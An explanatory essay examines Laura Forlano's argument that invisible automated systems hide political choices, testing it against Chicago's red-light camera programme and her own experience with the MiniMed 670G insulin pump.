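# Laura Forlano on the hidden politics of algorithms and how to hold automated systems to account

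## Who is Laura Forlano, and what does she mean by invisible algorithms?

Laura Forlano is a design researcher and social scientist who studies how people live with networked computing, in cities and on their own bodies. She earned her doctorate in communications at Columbia University with a dissertation on Wi-Fi hotspots, *When Code Meets Place* (2008). According to the lecture society Long Now Boston, she taught at the Illinois Institute of Technology's Institute of Design in Chicago from 2011 to 2022. She is now a professor of art and design and of communication studies at Northeastern University in Boston. Her Northeastern profile, *Laura Forlano*, lists workshops, games, exhibitions, speculative videos and performances among her methods. Her book *Cyborg*, written with the anthropologist Danya Glabau, came out in 2024.

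An algorithm is a set of rules, usually run by a computer, that turns an input such as a sensor reading into an output such as a ticket or a dose. Forlano writes about the whole automated system, which includes the algorithm and the sensors, data, people, contracts and procedures that let it act. In *Invisible Algorithms, Invisible Politics*, an essay for the online magazine Public Books, she argues that people who design such systems to go unnoticed also hide the political choices inside them. She draws on the ideas of a computer scientist who wanted machines to go unnoticed and a political theorist who thought machines could settle political questions.

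### Disappearing computers and political machines

Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, opened *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991) with a sentence that Forlano quotes: "The most profound technologies are those that disappear." He meant that they disappear psychologically, because people use them without noticing. Someone who reads well, for example, takes in a street sign without noticing the act of reading, and can think about the journey instead. Weiser wanted hundreds of computers in a room, all as unremarkable as the wiring in the walls.

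Weiser's engineering precedent was the electric motor. A factory around 1900 ran dozens or hundreds of machines from one engine, while a typical car in 1991 had twenty-two separate motors, according to its shop manual. Weiser wrote that a driver might, with effort, notice each one starting, "but there would be no point to it." Designers who followed him aimed for seamlessness, meaning that a technology should work without its user noticing its parts, limits or joins.

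Weiser saw dangers in this himself. In his group's experimental offices, staff wore badges that reported their location, and doors opened only for the right wearer. He warned that rooms full of linked sensors could "make totalitarianism up to now seem like sheerest anarchy", and he proposed encryption, pseudonyms and systems that no intruder could enter without leaving traces. Those measures protect the data but don't address who decides which badge opens which door, a question that people whose badges open every door have little reason to ask.

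Langdon Winner had asked similar questions a decade earlier. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) examined the provocative idea that "technical things have political qualities" and described two ways this could be true. Sometimes the design or arrangement of a device becomes a way to settle an issue in a community. Other technologies seem to require, or at least suit, a particular kind of political relationship.

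California's mechanical tomato harvester shows how a device can settle an issue and have political effects that nobody planned. The machine cut the plants, shook the fruit loose and, in later models, sorted it electronically, all in a single pass. Most small growers could not afford it, so production shifted to fewer, larger growers, and pickers lost their jobs. Winner noted that William Friedland and Amy Barton, who had studied the controversy, concluded that the machine's developers had not intended to concentrate the industry.

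Forlano puts Winner's words "have politics" in quotation marks in her essay, and most of her argument depends only on a mild version of his claim, that somebody could have arranged the system differently and that the arrangement they chose favours some people over others. She sometimes goes further, as when she writes that criteria such as efficiency and convenience "further the goals of neoliberal capitalism". That is a claim about a whole economic order, and an example of one badly designed system could not establish it.

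### From city Wi-Fi to the smart city

Forlano came to Weiser's ideal through her doctoral research on NYCwireless, a non-profit that put free Wi-Fi into New York's parks. She sat on its board from January 2005. American cities were announcing their own wireless networks at the time, and Houston's brochure promised residents a connection "anytime, anywhere". In *Anytime? Anywhere?*, Forlano argued that the slogan misdescribed both the technology and its users. She searched a newspaper database in May 2007 and found more than 1,800 articles containing that phrase or "anytime, anyplace", some 690 of them about mobile or wireless technology. She traced the language to computer science, particularly ubiquitous computing, the field that grew out of Weiser's work.

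Her case rested partly on the physical limits of Wi-Fi. A typical network then reached 300 to 1,000 feet, and its signal often failed to get through walls, so a city that wanted to cover every home would have had to pay for many repeaters. For the rest of her case, Forlano gathered 1,362 survey responses from users in New York, Montreal and Budapest and held 29 hour-long interviews. In New York, 40% of respondents said that Wi-Fi was the reason they went to their usual hotspot, and 58% said they wanted to get out of the home or office. Some people stayed on the same network for up to twelve hours a day. One man travelled twenty minutes every weekend to work on his food and wine website in Bryant Park, where he liked the chairs, which have a desk and a cup-holder. Forlano concluded that cities should build networks around places where people already gather, and that those places would differ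 from city to city.

Forlano's survey mostly reached people who already used hotspots and hardly anyone whom a citywide signal might have brought online, because she recruited through fliers, mailing lists and the networks' own log-in pages. Asked what they liked about wireless access, 29% of respondents named mobility or the freedom to work in different places, which is close to what the slogan promised. Her evidence is good against the idea that place has stopped mattering, but weaker against wide coverage as a goal, where her case relies more on the cost of the repeaters.

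Forlano's interest in invisibility already appears in the Wi-Fi paper. She took from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star the observation that people notice infrastructure, the shared systems that other activities depend on, mainly when it fails. Wi-Fi seemed to her harder to see than water or electricity, which at least have taps and switches. One rainy day in June 2006 she sat almost alone in City Hall Park in lower Manhattan and measured more traffic on the park's network than she had ever observed there. She thought people in the surrounding buildings might be using it, or a videographer might be sending footage of a graduation ceremony nearby. At home she had a router that a fellow board member had built in a clear plastic lunchbox, and she could tell from its blinking lights when other people were on her connection.

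By 2013 the sales pitch had grown from wireless networks to the "smart city", which runs its services on sensors and data. In *Making waves*, Forlano linked the enthusiasm to fiscal pressure on American cities, which advocates said digital technology could make more efficient and more attractive. In a conference paper of the same year, *Resisting and Remaking the Smart City and the 'Internet of Things'*, she examined the values behind the pitch. Companies and city governments spoke of efficiency, productivity, innovation and security, while advocates of open technology spoke of privacy, openness and transparency. She argued that both camps repeated three myths: that computing is everywhere, that it is invisible, and that people can reach the internet "anytime, anywhere".

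She wrote there that these technologies are not invisible and also that they should not be. The two claims make most sense together if people try to make the technologies invisible, through casings, brochures and habits of speech, but never fully succeed. Her remedies are consistent with that reading. She recommended "seamful" design, in which designers acknowledge the gaps in a network and use them. She also pointed to Timo Arnall's *Immaterials*, a project that used sensors and light painting to show the shape of wireless networks in the streets of Oslo.

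Light painting can reveal a radio signal, but it can't show what a city does with the data it collects. *Interfacing Urban Intelligence*, in Places Journal, found that a "black box" control system, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, almost always underlies the services smart cities offer the public. Residents can report a missed rubbish collection, but they have no right to know what happens to their personal data each time they drive through a toll booth.

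### The essay and its three books

*Invisible Algorithms, Invisible Politics* had appeared by February 2018, when No Tech Magazine reposted a passage from it. It cannot be much older, because Forlano discusses the iPhone X, which Apple announced in September 2017. The essay is a review of books that e-flux, in *The "Invisibility of Technology" and its Perils*, lists as *The Stuff of Bits* by Paul Dourish, *Heteromation* by Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, and *What Algorithms Want* by Ed Finn, and describes as studies of the perils of technology that people do not see.

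Forlano writes that for decades politicians, executives, journalists, engineers and film-makers have praised a shift from the material to the virtual, as if all of life came down to ones and zeros. This makes it easy to forget that digital technologies depend on human bodies, environmental resources and political economies. Of the three books, Dourish's is the closest to this complaint. He looks at spreadsheets, databases and network protocols as things with a material form, which affects what people can do with them. Ekbia and Nardi use the word "heteromation" to describe how companies profit from unpaid or poorly paid work that people do through computers, often without thinking of it as work.

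Engineers write "invisibility" and "seamlessness" into their specifications to improve a user's experience, and Forlano argues that in doing so they also settle ethical questions. Few people object, because qualities such as safety and convenience are "difficult to argue against". Her main example is Chicago's troubled red-light camera programme. She sees algorithms as "flawed extensions of human creation", which copy their makers' biases into the background of daily life and can make existing inequalities worse. Finn's book similarly treats algorithms as products of culture as much as of mathematics. In response, Forlano calls for "a deeper engagement with the material realities of digital technologies".

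The iPhone X is an awkward example for her. On its blog, Oxford University Press (2017) contrasted Weiser's ideals with the strategy of Apple's Steve Jobs, who wanted "end-to-end control" over a family of portable screens. It reported that Weiser had foreseen that sort of future and "wanted little part of it". In 1991 Weiser had complained that even the most powerful portable computer "still focuses attention on a single box", and people look at their phones all day. Forlano leaves open whether the phone's disappearance is "literal or metaphorical", but the difference matters to her argument. What goes unseen in a phone is mostly the labour, the minerals and the commercial terms behind it, whereas Weiser was describing a skilled user who no longer has to think about a tool but may know well how it works and who made it.

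### Unnoticed, secret or seemingly neutral

In the essay, Forlano writes that computing has faded into the background, that people have actively concealed its politics, and that promises of impartiality have taken it out of the public eye. She treats all three as one condition, invisibility. They are worth separating because a system can be invisible in one of these ways but not the others, and a remedy for one may not help with the rest.

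Some systems are invisible only because people don't notice them. NYCwireless was committed to open-source software, which anyone can read, yet a person could cross a park with no hint that it had a network. Designers can address this on their own by putting up a sign, adding a light or, as NYCwireless did, showing a log-in page that lists who else is online. But these cues take up attention, and Weiser had a point that a driver who had to keep track of twenty-two motors would drive badly. So designers have to choose when to make a system noticeable. The obvious times are when it fails and when it does something to a person that the person might want to dispute.

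Secrecy is a different problem. People who apply for a mortgage are acutely aware of their credit scores, but the firm that calculates a score can keep its formula secret as commercial property. A clearer screen will not help them if its designer isn't allowed to show how the score is calculated. Somebody needs a legal right to inspect such a system, which might come from a public-records law, a court order, or a clause that a city insists on before it signs a contract. Forlano's call for deeper engagement is least helpful here, because being curious about a system doesn't give a citizen the power to inspect it.

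A system can also be easy to see and fully public and still seem neutral. Suppose the managers of Weiser's building pinned to the wall a list of which badges open which doors. Staff would use those doors every day and could read the list whenever they liked, but they might still think of it as a technical security matter with nothing to argue about. A sign or a disclosure law wouldn't change that. A critic would have to show that the managers could have chosen a different list, and who gained and who lost from the one they chose. Staff would then need somewhere to complain, and someone there with the authority to change the list.

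## How can an engineering specification make a political choice?

Forlano is more interested in specifications that don't look political, such as safety, efficiency and convenience, than in those plainly about who has power over whom, such as a list of badges and doors. To build something "safe" or "efficient", engineers have to decide whose safety counts and who will be worse off. Few people question these decisions because hardly anyone opposes safety. The finished system works in the background and seems impartial, so the people it harms may never learn that anyone made a choice. If they were already disadvantaged, the system can widen the gap. Forlano concludes that the public needs to examine such systems closely, including their hardware, data and services.

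Forlano's example is Chicago, which began using red-light cameras in 2003. Redflex, the company that ran them for the first ten years, claimed on its website that its technology could "reliably and consistently address negative driving behaviors" at intersections with a history of crashes. Forlano rejects this claim, citing cameras at intersections with no such history, malfunctions, illegal tickets after yellow lights shorter than federal limits allow, and tickets issued outside enforcement hours. She adds that poorer residents were more likely to suffer from these problems.

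Her complaint about hours fits the city's speed cameras but not red-light cameras, which work around the clock. Near schools, speed cameras may operate only on school days between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., according to the Chicago Department of Transportation's *2014 Annual Report City of Chicago Automated Enforcement Program* (2015).

### From a yellow light to a $100 fine

The fullest account is the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Red-Light Camera Program Review* (2014), which the mayor and council requested after the Chicago Tribune found unexplained spikes in ticketing. Redflex's system used sensors under the road to detect cars. If a car approached at 15 mph or more as the light turned red, the system took two photographs and saved twelve seconds of video. It also recorded the car's speed, the length of the yellow light and how long the light had been red.

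An employee of the camera company then checked the images against written rules. The rules Xerox used after it replaced Redflex in 2014 required the front tyres to be behind the stop line in the first photograph and the rear tyres to be past it in the second. A reviewer at IBM repeated the check and retyped the number plate. The city looked up the owner's address and posted a $100 ticket. Owners could dispute a ticket before an administrative judge, who decided whether a violation was more likely than not. Between 2007 and 2013, owners contested 4.6% of roughly 4.1 million tickets and won about one in ten of those cases.

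Two people therefore looked at every ticket, but both applied thresholds that someone else had set, including the minimum length of a yellow light. The federal manual says a yellow light should last at least three seconds. A signal set to three seconds can run slightly short when its power supply fluctuates, and an industry standard tolerates a deviation of a tenth of a second. The city had told Redflex to reject any event with a recorded yellow under 3.0 seconds, but it told Xerox to accept 2.9. Xerox's software also cut off the digits after the first decimal place instead of rounding, so it could record a yellow light of 2.999 seconds as 2.9.

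Brockway (2014), in *City Watchdog Slams Management of Red-Light Camera Program*, reported that by the transportation department's own count, it had issued about 77,000 tickets in 2014 that showed a yellow light of 2.9 seconds. Those drivers would have owed nothing under the old cut-off, but at $100 per ticket, their fines came to $7.7 million.

The lights themselves had not changed, although a headline in the ABA Journal gave that impression. Streetsblog Chicago's *Inspector General Issues a Reality Check on Trib's Red Light Cam Spin* (2014) quotes an interview in which Joseph Ferguson, the inspector general, said the drivers "were all pretty much still breaking the law". A department spokesman said state law allowed such small deviations. Forlano's word "illegal" is therefore too strong, though some of the city's own judges shared her view. Chicagoist (2014) reported that one judge regularly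 threw out 60% to 70% of disputed red-light tickets because the yellow light looked too short. The city's lawyers responded by trying to arrange training for the judges. In September 2014 the department went back to 3.0 seconds.

The episode still illustrates Forlano's point. Engineers wrote the tolerance to judge whether a signal is working properly. Whether to fine a driver who runs a red light after a slightly short yellow is a separate question, and the city decided it without announcing the decision. It could defend either answer as fair or safe. The old cut-off spared tens of thousands of people a fine for running a red light, while the new one made drivers pay for small variations in the city's own equipment. Alderman Scott Waguespack asked whether the change had been "a money decision or a safety decision", and complained that nobody had explained it.

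The three-second yellow light is also a choice. According to Chicagoist, Chicago had the shortest yellow lights of any major city with red-light cameras, while other cities were lengthening theirs to reduce rear-end crashes. On its *Red Light Camera Enforcement* page, the Chicago Department of Transportation argues that drivers would soon learn to use the extra time, and that longer yellows could slow traffic and put pedestrians at risk. These concerns are reasonable, but they involve weighing some road users' interests against others'. The department did give drivers more leeway in March 2017, when it raised the grace period after the light turns red from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, according to its *Red Light Camera Program* display boards.

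Other settings changed without anyone apparently choosing it. At 119th and Halsted streets in 2011, the speed that triggered the camera fell from 15 mph to as low as 5 mph for about seven weeks, which led to 1,618 extra tickets. A technician inspected the site during that time and noted nothing wrong with the trigger speed. At another intersection, a sensor in the right-turn lane was mostly not working for four and a half years. The Chicago Office of Inspector General estimated that the city missed up to 45,444 violations there, by multiplying a shortfall of 28 a day by 1,623 days. The estimate is rough, but it weakens the idea that the city ran its cameras simply to raise money, because the missed tickets, at $100 each, would have come to more than $4.5 million.

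### What the settlement was about

Forlano opens the example with the $38.75 million settlement of July 2017, under which, she writes, the city would repay part of the cost to drivers who were "unfairly ticketed". According to the City of Chicago's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the dispute was about how the city handled the tickets, not whether the cameras had made mistakes. Two vehicle owners had neither paid nor asked for a hearing by the date on their notices. They alleged that the city then found them liable without sending a required second notice, shortened their time to respond, and charged some late penalties after 21 days instead of 25. A second suit challenged a 2016 ordinance that offered owners another chance to contest such tickets.

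Techdirt's *Judge Voids Tons Of Chicago Traffic Camera Tickets Over Due Process Concerns* reported that a judge had let the first suit proceed because the city had skipped a step in its own code. According to WTTW News' *City Settles Red Light Camera Lawsuit for $38.75 Million* (2017), the city's lawyers feared a judgment of more than $250 million, and the deal could affect 1.2 million drivers. Tassin (2017) reported that the deal consisted of $26.75 million in refunds and $12 million in forgiven debt. It also covered speed-camera tickets. A driver correctly filmed running a red light could claim up to half the money back if the suits covered the ticket.

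The settlement is therefore not evidence that the cameras malfunctioned or that the yellow lights were too short, and relying on it weakens Forlano's example. It is relevant to the automated system as a whole, which includes notices and deadlines, because a late penalty set four days early can cost a driver money just as a badly set sensor can. But the city had already publicly established the proper procedure, and the drivers needed a court to enforce it because officials did not follow it. The 2.9-second threshold was different because it was a new rule that the public didn't know about.

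### Equal rules on unequal streets

Forlano's claim about poorer residents has held up better. In *Red-Light and Speed Cameras* (2022), a study for the city, Sutton and Tilahun of the University of Illinois Chicago examined 289 red-light cameras and 149 speed cameras. They matched about 2.7 million tickets from 2016 to 2019 to the neighbourhoods where the vehicles were registered. Their models accounted for nearby cameras, road layout, income, access to shops and the number of ride-hailing trips by drivers from each area. Majority-Black areas had the most tickets per household, followed by majority-Latino areas, although neither had significantly more cameras nearby.

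The news organisation ProPublica found a similar pattern with a simpler method. It took 3.1 million tickets issued to Chicago residents between 2015 and 2019 and calculated the number per household in each ZIP code. Majority-Black ZIP codes had 27% of households but received 38% of the tickets, or about four per household. Majority-Hispanic ZIP codes received more than three per household, and majority-white ones fewer than two.

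Both investigations suggest that the roads are a large part of the cause. Sutton and Tilahun found that red-light cameras within 350 feet of a freeway made up about 13% of cameras but issued 31% of red-light tickets. Such cameras were more common in majority-Black neighbourhoods, where they made up 21% of the total. ProPublica compared two speed cameras on streets with the same 30 mph limit. In 2020, the one beside a steel plant on a four-lane stretch of West 127th Street, in a majority-Black neighbourhood, issued 22,389 tickets for going at least 11 mph over the limit. The other issued five, on a two-lane street beside a park in a whiter, richer neighbourhood, where drivers had to steer around a pedestrian island.

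Neither investigation could directly measure how much people in each area drove. Some of the gap may come from longer commutes or from having to drive to a grocery shop, though those are inequalities too. The late penalties are easier to interpret. Low-income residents incurred extra fees on 46% of their tickets, and upper-income residents on 17%. A flat $100 fine could grow to $244 for people who couldn't pay it on time. Sutton and Tilahun recommended scaling fines to people's ability to pay and no longer doubling them for late payment.

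Forlano writes that automated systems copy human biases and make existing inequalities worse. The Chicago findings strongly support the second claim, but they give little sign that the cameras copied anybody's prejudice, because a camera applied the same threshold to every car. Planners had built wide, fast roads through some neighbourhoods and quieter ones through others, and the city then fined everyone the same amount for speeding, even where the road encouraged it.

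### Lives saved, bribes paid and a scandal exposed

A defender of the cameras could accept all of this and reply that they save lives. Sutton and Tilahun estimated that from 2015 to 2017 there were 15% fewer fatal and severe-injury crashes near 101 speed cameras than there would have been without them, and 12% fewer injury and fatal crashes overall, a reduction of 204. For red-light cameras, the city cites a 2017 Northwestern University review, which found that they reduced injury crashes by 10% and angle and turning crashes, the most dangerous kinds, by 19%. The city's later figures are weaker evidence. Angle crashes at camera intersections in 2022 were at 55% of their 2005 level, but the city didn't compare these intersections with ones without cameras, and many other things may have changed in seventeen years.

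So Forlano goes too far when she flatly dismisses Redflex's safety claim, but her argument doesn't depend on the cameras being useless. Even if a device prevents deaths, who should pay for it, and how much, is still an open question. The benefits are also uneven: about 70% of the speed-camera sites became safer, and Sutton and Tilahun found little relationship between the number of tickets a camera issued and its effect on safety. In 2017 the transportation department itself proposed removing red-light cameras from six intersections where they had issued many tickets with no matching fall in crashes, and safety can't justify the fines at sites like those.

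Cameras might also be fairer than the police. Ionescu's *Study: Chicago Speed Cameras More Equitable Than Police* (2024) summarised research co-authored by Tilahun that found Chicago's speed cameras issued tickets in closer proportion to the community's racial makeup than police officers did. This is compatible with Tilahun's earlier findings, because cameras can burden Black households unequally and still be an improvement on officers. They also spare drivers a roadside encounter that might turn violent. But camera tickets can still leave drivers in debt, so the case for replacing police stops is stronger if the city also changes the fines.

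A more damaging objection is that much of what went wrong in Chicago was ordinary corruption, which required no algorithm. John Bills, the official who managed the programme, took $2,000 for each of the 384 cameras installed, according to Burton's *Red-Light Camera Company to Pay $20 Million Settlement to City of Chicago*. A federal court sentenced him to ten years in prison, and Redflex's former chief executive received 30 months. *Automated Stategraft*, a law essay, argues that automation speeds up the harm when officials take people's money unlawfully. This answers the objection well in the case of the missing notices, because an office working by hand would have struggled to make the same mistake a million times.

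The bribes help explain one of Forlano's complaints. The city paid Redflex for each camera the company installed and maintained, with nothing extra for tickets, so Bills and Redflex both gained from more cameras whether or not an intersection was dangerous. A 2013 audit found that the city could not show it had chosen the sites for safety, and in January 2014 the city removed 32 cameras from intersections with few right-angle crashes. But bribery can't explain the 2.9-second threshold, because the city adopted it after dropping Redflex, and Ferguson saw no sign of ill intent. The threshold is the choice that best fits Forlano's argument, since honest officials made it using a technical standard.

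These cameras are also hard to call invisible. The city puts warning signs on every approach to a camera intersection, including approaches that no camera covers. The scandal came out by familiar means. The Tribune reported on Bills from 2012 and on the ticket spikes in 2014, and an inspector general's review and then a class action followed.

Drivers could not see the cameras' settings. The transportation department didn't know about the spikes until reporters pointed them out, and some went back years. By then Xerox had wiped the computers at the intersections, along with whatever maintenance records Redflex had kept on them. Investigators never found the cause at nine of the twelve intersections. When the city offered to have the suspect tickets rechecked, an outside firm reviewed 3,268 and upheld 95.8% of them. Most of the drivers had therefore run the light, but a hearing about one driver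 could not have revealed that a camera's trigger speed had dropped. The Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended that the city publish such settings and announce any changes to them.

The next time the city changed a threshold, it did so publicly, but the change was still disputed. In October 2020 Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed that speed cameras ticket drivers from 6 mph over the limit instead of 10, and the council approved the change as part of the 2021 budget. In 2021 the city issued more than 1.4 million tickets for speeds between 6 and 10 mph over, more than in the previous eight years combined. A spokesman for the Active Transportation Alliance, which supports camera enforcement, objected that the city was exposing more people to tickets without understanding the effect on racial equity. According to ProPublica, Sutton and Tilahun's early results had shown officials by April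 2020 at the latest that the cameras sent the most tickets to predominantly Black ZIP codes.

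## What does living with an automated insulin pump show about accountability?

Forlano has worn an automated system day and night since 2013, whereas a Chicago driver may encounter a camera's settings only when a ticket arrives. She has type 1 diabetes, a disease that destroys the body's ability to make insulin, the hormone that lets glucose pass from the blood into cells. Too little insulin raises her blood glucose, and too much can lower it until she is confused, faint or in a coma. From 2018 to 2022 she used Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial pump that both raised and lowered its wearer's insulin automatically.

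Forlano had already written about her devices in *Data Rituals in Intimate Infrastructures* (2017), which uses "intimate infrastructure" to mean networked systems that a person lives with on or in the body. Hers stopped working properly if she went more than twenty feet from the monitor's receiver. She calls herself a "disabled cyborg", meaning that her machines are disabled too, with their own gaps and failures. "Data rituals" are the routines that develop around the readings. Before she had a pump, she would leave a restaurant table when the food came, prick her finger in a toilet stall, calculate a dose and inject it while her friends waited and the pizza went cold. With the pump, she could count the carbohydrates and press a few buttons at the table.

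### From a sensor reading to a dose

The 670G's sensor sat under the skin and measured glucose in the fluid between cells. A transmitter sent the readings to the pump, where software adjusted the background supply of insulin every five minutes, according to *Current Diabetes Technology*. The software was a proportional-integral-derivative controller, a standard engineering method. It set each dose from the gap between the current reading and a target, how that gap had built up over time, and how fast the reading was changing. Medtronic fixed the target at 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* (Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues, 2019) explains that users could raise it temporarily to 150 for exercise.

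Medtronic called this Auto Mode, but users still had to enter the carbohydrates in each meal. They also had to calibrate the sensor with a finger-prick blood test every twelve hours, and whenever the pump prompted them. The pump could return to Manual Mode, which used preset doses, if the sensor lost its signal or expired, if glucose stayed too high or low, or if the insulin line became blocked. Forlenza and colleagues studied 105 children, who left Auto Mode an average of 5.8 times a week. A missed calibration was one of the most common reasons, so a user who slept through the prompt could lose the automation overnight.

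### Nine alerts a day

Forlano (2026), in *Living in an Algorithmic Error*, reported that her pump's alarm history listed 286 alerts and alarms for July 2019, just over nine a day. By her count, 65 (23%) concerned an urgent medical need, and the other 221 (77%) were prompts to look after the equipment.

Her extract for 7 July lists thirteen messages. Calibration prompts came at 6.06, 7.11 and 8.16 a.m., and the sensor expired at 8.56. The new one needed up to two hours to warm up, and the pump prompted her to calibrate it at 11.34. Two low-glucose alerts followed in the afternoon, and another calibration prompt came just after 6 p.m. At 10.19 p.m. the pump warned that it was running out of insulin.

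Forlano concludes that "there is no such thing as 'automated'", and says she sometimes couldn't tell whether the machine was taking care of her or she was taking care of it. Taken literally, the first claim is too strong, because software that runs every five minutes can adjust a dose 288 times a day, which no patient could do by hand. But the automation also created work, because someone had to maintain the equipment. Her tally leaves out some of that work, such as entering meals. It may also overstate the number of separate problems, since the three early prompts on 7 July look like reminders about one overdue calibration. Her two categories also overlap, because she accepts that keeping the pump running is an urgent medical matter.

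One alert, "Alert on Low", treated a glucose reading of 80 mg/dL as normal and 79 as too low. Forlano writes that at 80 she might be dreaming, while at 79 she faced hours of broken sleep and a day as a "T1D zombie". The sensor was not precise enough to make a one-point difference meaningful. In the children's trial, its readings differed from blood tests by an average of 12%, or nine to ten points at 80 mg/dL. Any alarm still needs a cut-off, and an early warning gives a sleeper time to eat something before her glucose becomes dangerously low.

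The alarm therefore presented a judgement as a measurement. Somebody had decided how many unnecessary awakenings to accept in order to avoid missing a dangerous low, much as Chicago's officials had decided what to do about a slightly short yellow light. The low alert was adjustable, and Forlenza and colleagues recommended 70 for the children, with a minimum of 65. Forlano does not say who chose 80 for her or whether anyone had told her she could lower it. If she could, a conversation with her diabetes trainer might have spared her some bad nights. It could not have changed the 120 target or the separate alarm at 50, which were fixed.

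### Fewer severe lows, less sleep

Forlano grants that the technology helps her. In *Feminism, Disability, and the Politics of Technology with Laura Forlano*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, she said that before the pump she often woke drenched in sweat, and went to sleep hoping she would not fall into a coma. Her face went numb while she was teaching. With the pump, those frequent severe lows had nearly ended. But she said that the system keeping her alive was "also ruining my life". From 2018 to 2022 she slept through the night no more than a few times a week, and she links the lost sleep to anxiety, irritability and depression.

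Forlano compares the 670G years with the time before 2013, when she had neither a pump nor a continuous monitor. Her earlier devices may therefore have done much to end the lows, but they also woke her up. In *Data Rituals*, she describes drinking juice at 4.11 a.m. because her monitor showed 52, although she felt fine. A finger-prick test at 4.30 showed 65, and on other nights her blood glucose was 20 to 60 points higher than the monitor showed. In 2016 she switched to a phone app with quieter, more adjustable alerts. Two years later, the 670G woke her for a new reason, which was that its sensor needed calibrating.

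### What the trials counted

Forlano wrote about regulation in "The Danger of Intimate Algorithms", an essay for Public Books. Gecan (2020), in *AI and Sleepless Nights*, quotes her claim that device companies, unlike drug makers, "are not required to conduct clinical trials" to evaluate side effects before they sell a product. The claim is wrong about her own pump, the 670G. A letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2016) to Medtronic confirms that the pump went through premarket approval, the agency's strictest route for devices. Her claim is more accurate for many lower-risk devices, because their makers can often get clearance by showing that a product closely resembles one already on sale.

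*Study Design and Data Analysis of Artificial Pancreas Device Systems* (Shankara, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reviews the two trials on which Medtronic based its application. One compared the sensor with laboratory blood tests in 89 people over a week. In the other, 126 people aged 14 to 75 used the pump for about three and a half months, including several nights under observation in a hotel. Nobody had severely low glucose or ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids that a lack of insulin can cause, but there were 24 episodes of severely high glucose.

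A narrower version of her complaint holds up well. FDA guidance recommended a randomised comparison with existing treatment, but the larger trial had no control group. The guidance also listed quality of life as an outcome that a company might measure. None of the outcomes that Shankara and colleagues describe concerns sleep or mood, so a pump could have done well on all of them even if it woke its users every night.

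Forlano wants the government to make companies treat social, cultural and psychological impacts as potential risks. The psychological part would be easy to adopt, since a company already following 126 people for three months could also give them a sleep questionnaire. It is harder to see how a regulator would measure a cultural impact or decide how much of one to allow. Delay also does harm, because people go on having lows while they wait for a better pump. The FDA approved Medtronic's 670G pump 103 days after the company applied, and the approval record lists a further study for after the launch. Such a study could include questions about sleep without delaying a useful device, if the FDA asked for them.

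She also criticises how the FDA deals with algorithms that change after approval. She writes that the agency has asked manufacturers to define "what" they intend an algorithm to become as it learns, and she thinks someone should also ask "who" its users aim to become. Congress made this kind of arrangement law in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing its intended changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, but it needs new permission for any significant change outside the plan.

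This commits a company in advance to something an outsider can check. But the company answers to the FDA, and the people wearing the device need not have any say in which changes go into the plan. Forlano gives an example of a change they might object to. One version of her system removed some options and made it harder for her to eat pizza, which might never show up in a safety test. In her words, diabetics experience "the body as a testbed". FDA paperwork gives some idea of how often these systems change. In December 2025, the FDA approved a version of the 670G's successor, the 780G, as supplement number 125 to the 670G's original application, according to its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025). Some supplements are minor, such as an earlier one that let users wear the sensor on the upper arm.

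### Was her experience typical?

Many other patients found the 670G hard to live with. In *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019) followed 79 patients at Stanford, aged 9 to 61. After a year, 26 of them (33%) had stopped using Auto Mode, and 16 of those blamed sensor problems. Alarms and calibration were a major concern. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reported that in a group of young patients, the share of time in Auto Mode fell from 65.5% in the first month to 51.2% at six months, and 30% gave up the system. The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) put the figure at nearly a fifth among first-time users.

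There was little sign of this in the trials. In the children's trial, which Medtronic staff helped to write up, the typical child spent 81% of the time in Auto Mode, nobody withdrew during the three-month study phase, and 102 of the 105 children chose to keep the system afterwards. Their families had training, regular visits and phone calls, and parents had to take part. Patients at an ordinary clinic had less help and more time to get tired of the alarms.

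These studies support Forlano's point about the burden of upkeep, but they did not measure sleep. Two-thirds of the Stanford patients were also still using Auto Mode after a year, mainly to keep their glucose in range for longer. Some families have slept better with automation. Parents in *Adolescents' and their parents' experiences of using a closed-loop system* said alarms rarely disturbed them, because their children's glucose stayed level overnight. They could also check their children's glucose on a handset without a finger-prick.

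Newer pumps have reduced the work. A trial that compared the 670G with its successor found fewer alerts and more time in range with the newer system, according to *New closed-loop insulin systems*. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reported that adolescents and adults in the successor's own trial left automatic mode 1.2 times a week, with about a quarter of those exits overnight. That is far below the 5.8 exits among children on the 670G, although the difference in age makes the comparison rough. Early users of the 780G still did an average of 3.4 finger-prick tests a day, according to *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*.

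Alarms are still a problem beyond this one model. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a December 2025 review, cited a survey in which about 70% of parents and caregivers of children with glucose monitors rated their own sleep as fairly bad or very bad. Parents of a diabetic child have other reasons to sleep badly, so the figure can't show how much the monitors contributed. In her 2026 essay, Forlano argues that the faults change with each version but never go away, and that waiting for a better model is no solution. The trials suggest that a better model did solve part of the problem for many people.

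### What one person's record can establish

Forlano's method is autoethnography, in which researchers use their own recorded experience as evidence about a wider social issue. She told The Good Robot that her stories are research into how humans live with technological systems, and are not meant to be confessional or even necessarily personal. Some of her field notes began as one-sentence emails she sent herself after the pump woke her and later expanded. The alarm history gives her a second record that doesn't depend on her memory.

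In December 2021 a piece of metal fell off the battery cap of Forlano's pump, and the pump would not start. She tried superglue. She says in the podcast that the company could deliver a new cap the following day, but in the 2026 essay that it would have taken several days. In both accounts, a diabetes trainer who had taught her three years earlier brought her a spare that afternoon. The delivery date doesn't affect her argument, but the discrepancy illustrates why the timestamps for July 2019 are stronger evidence than any recollection.

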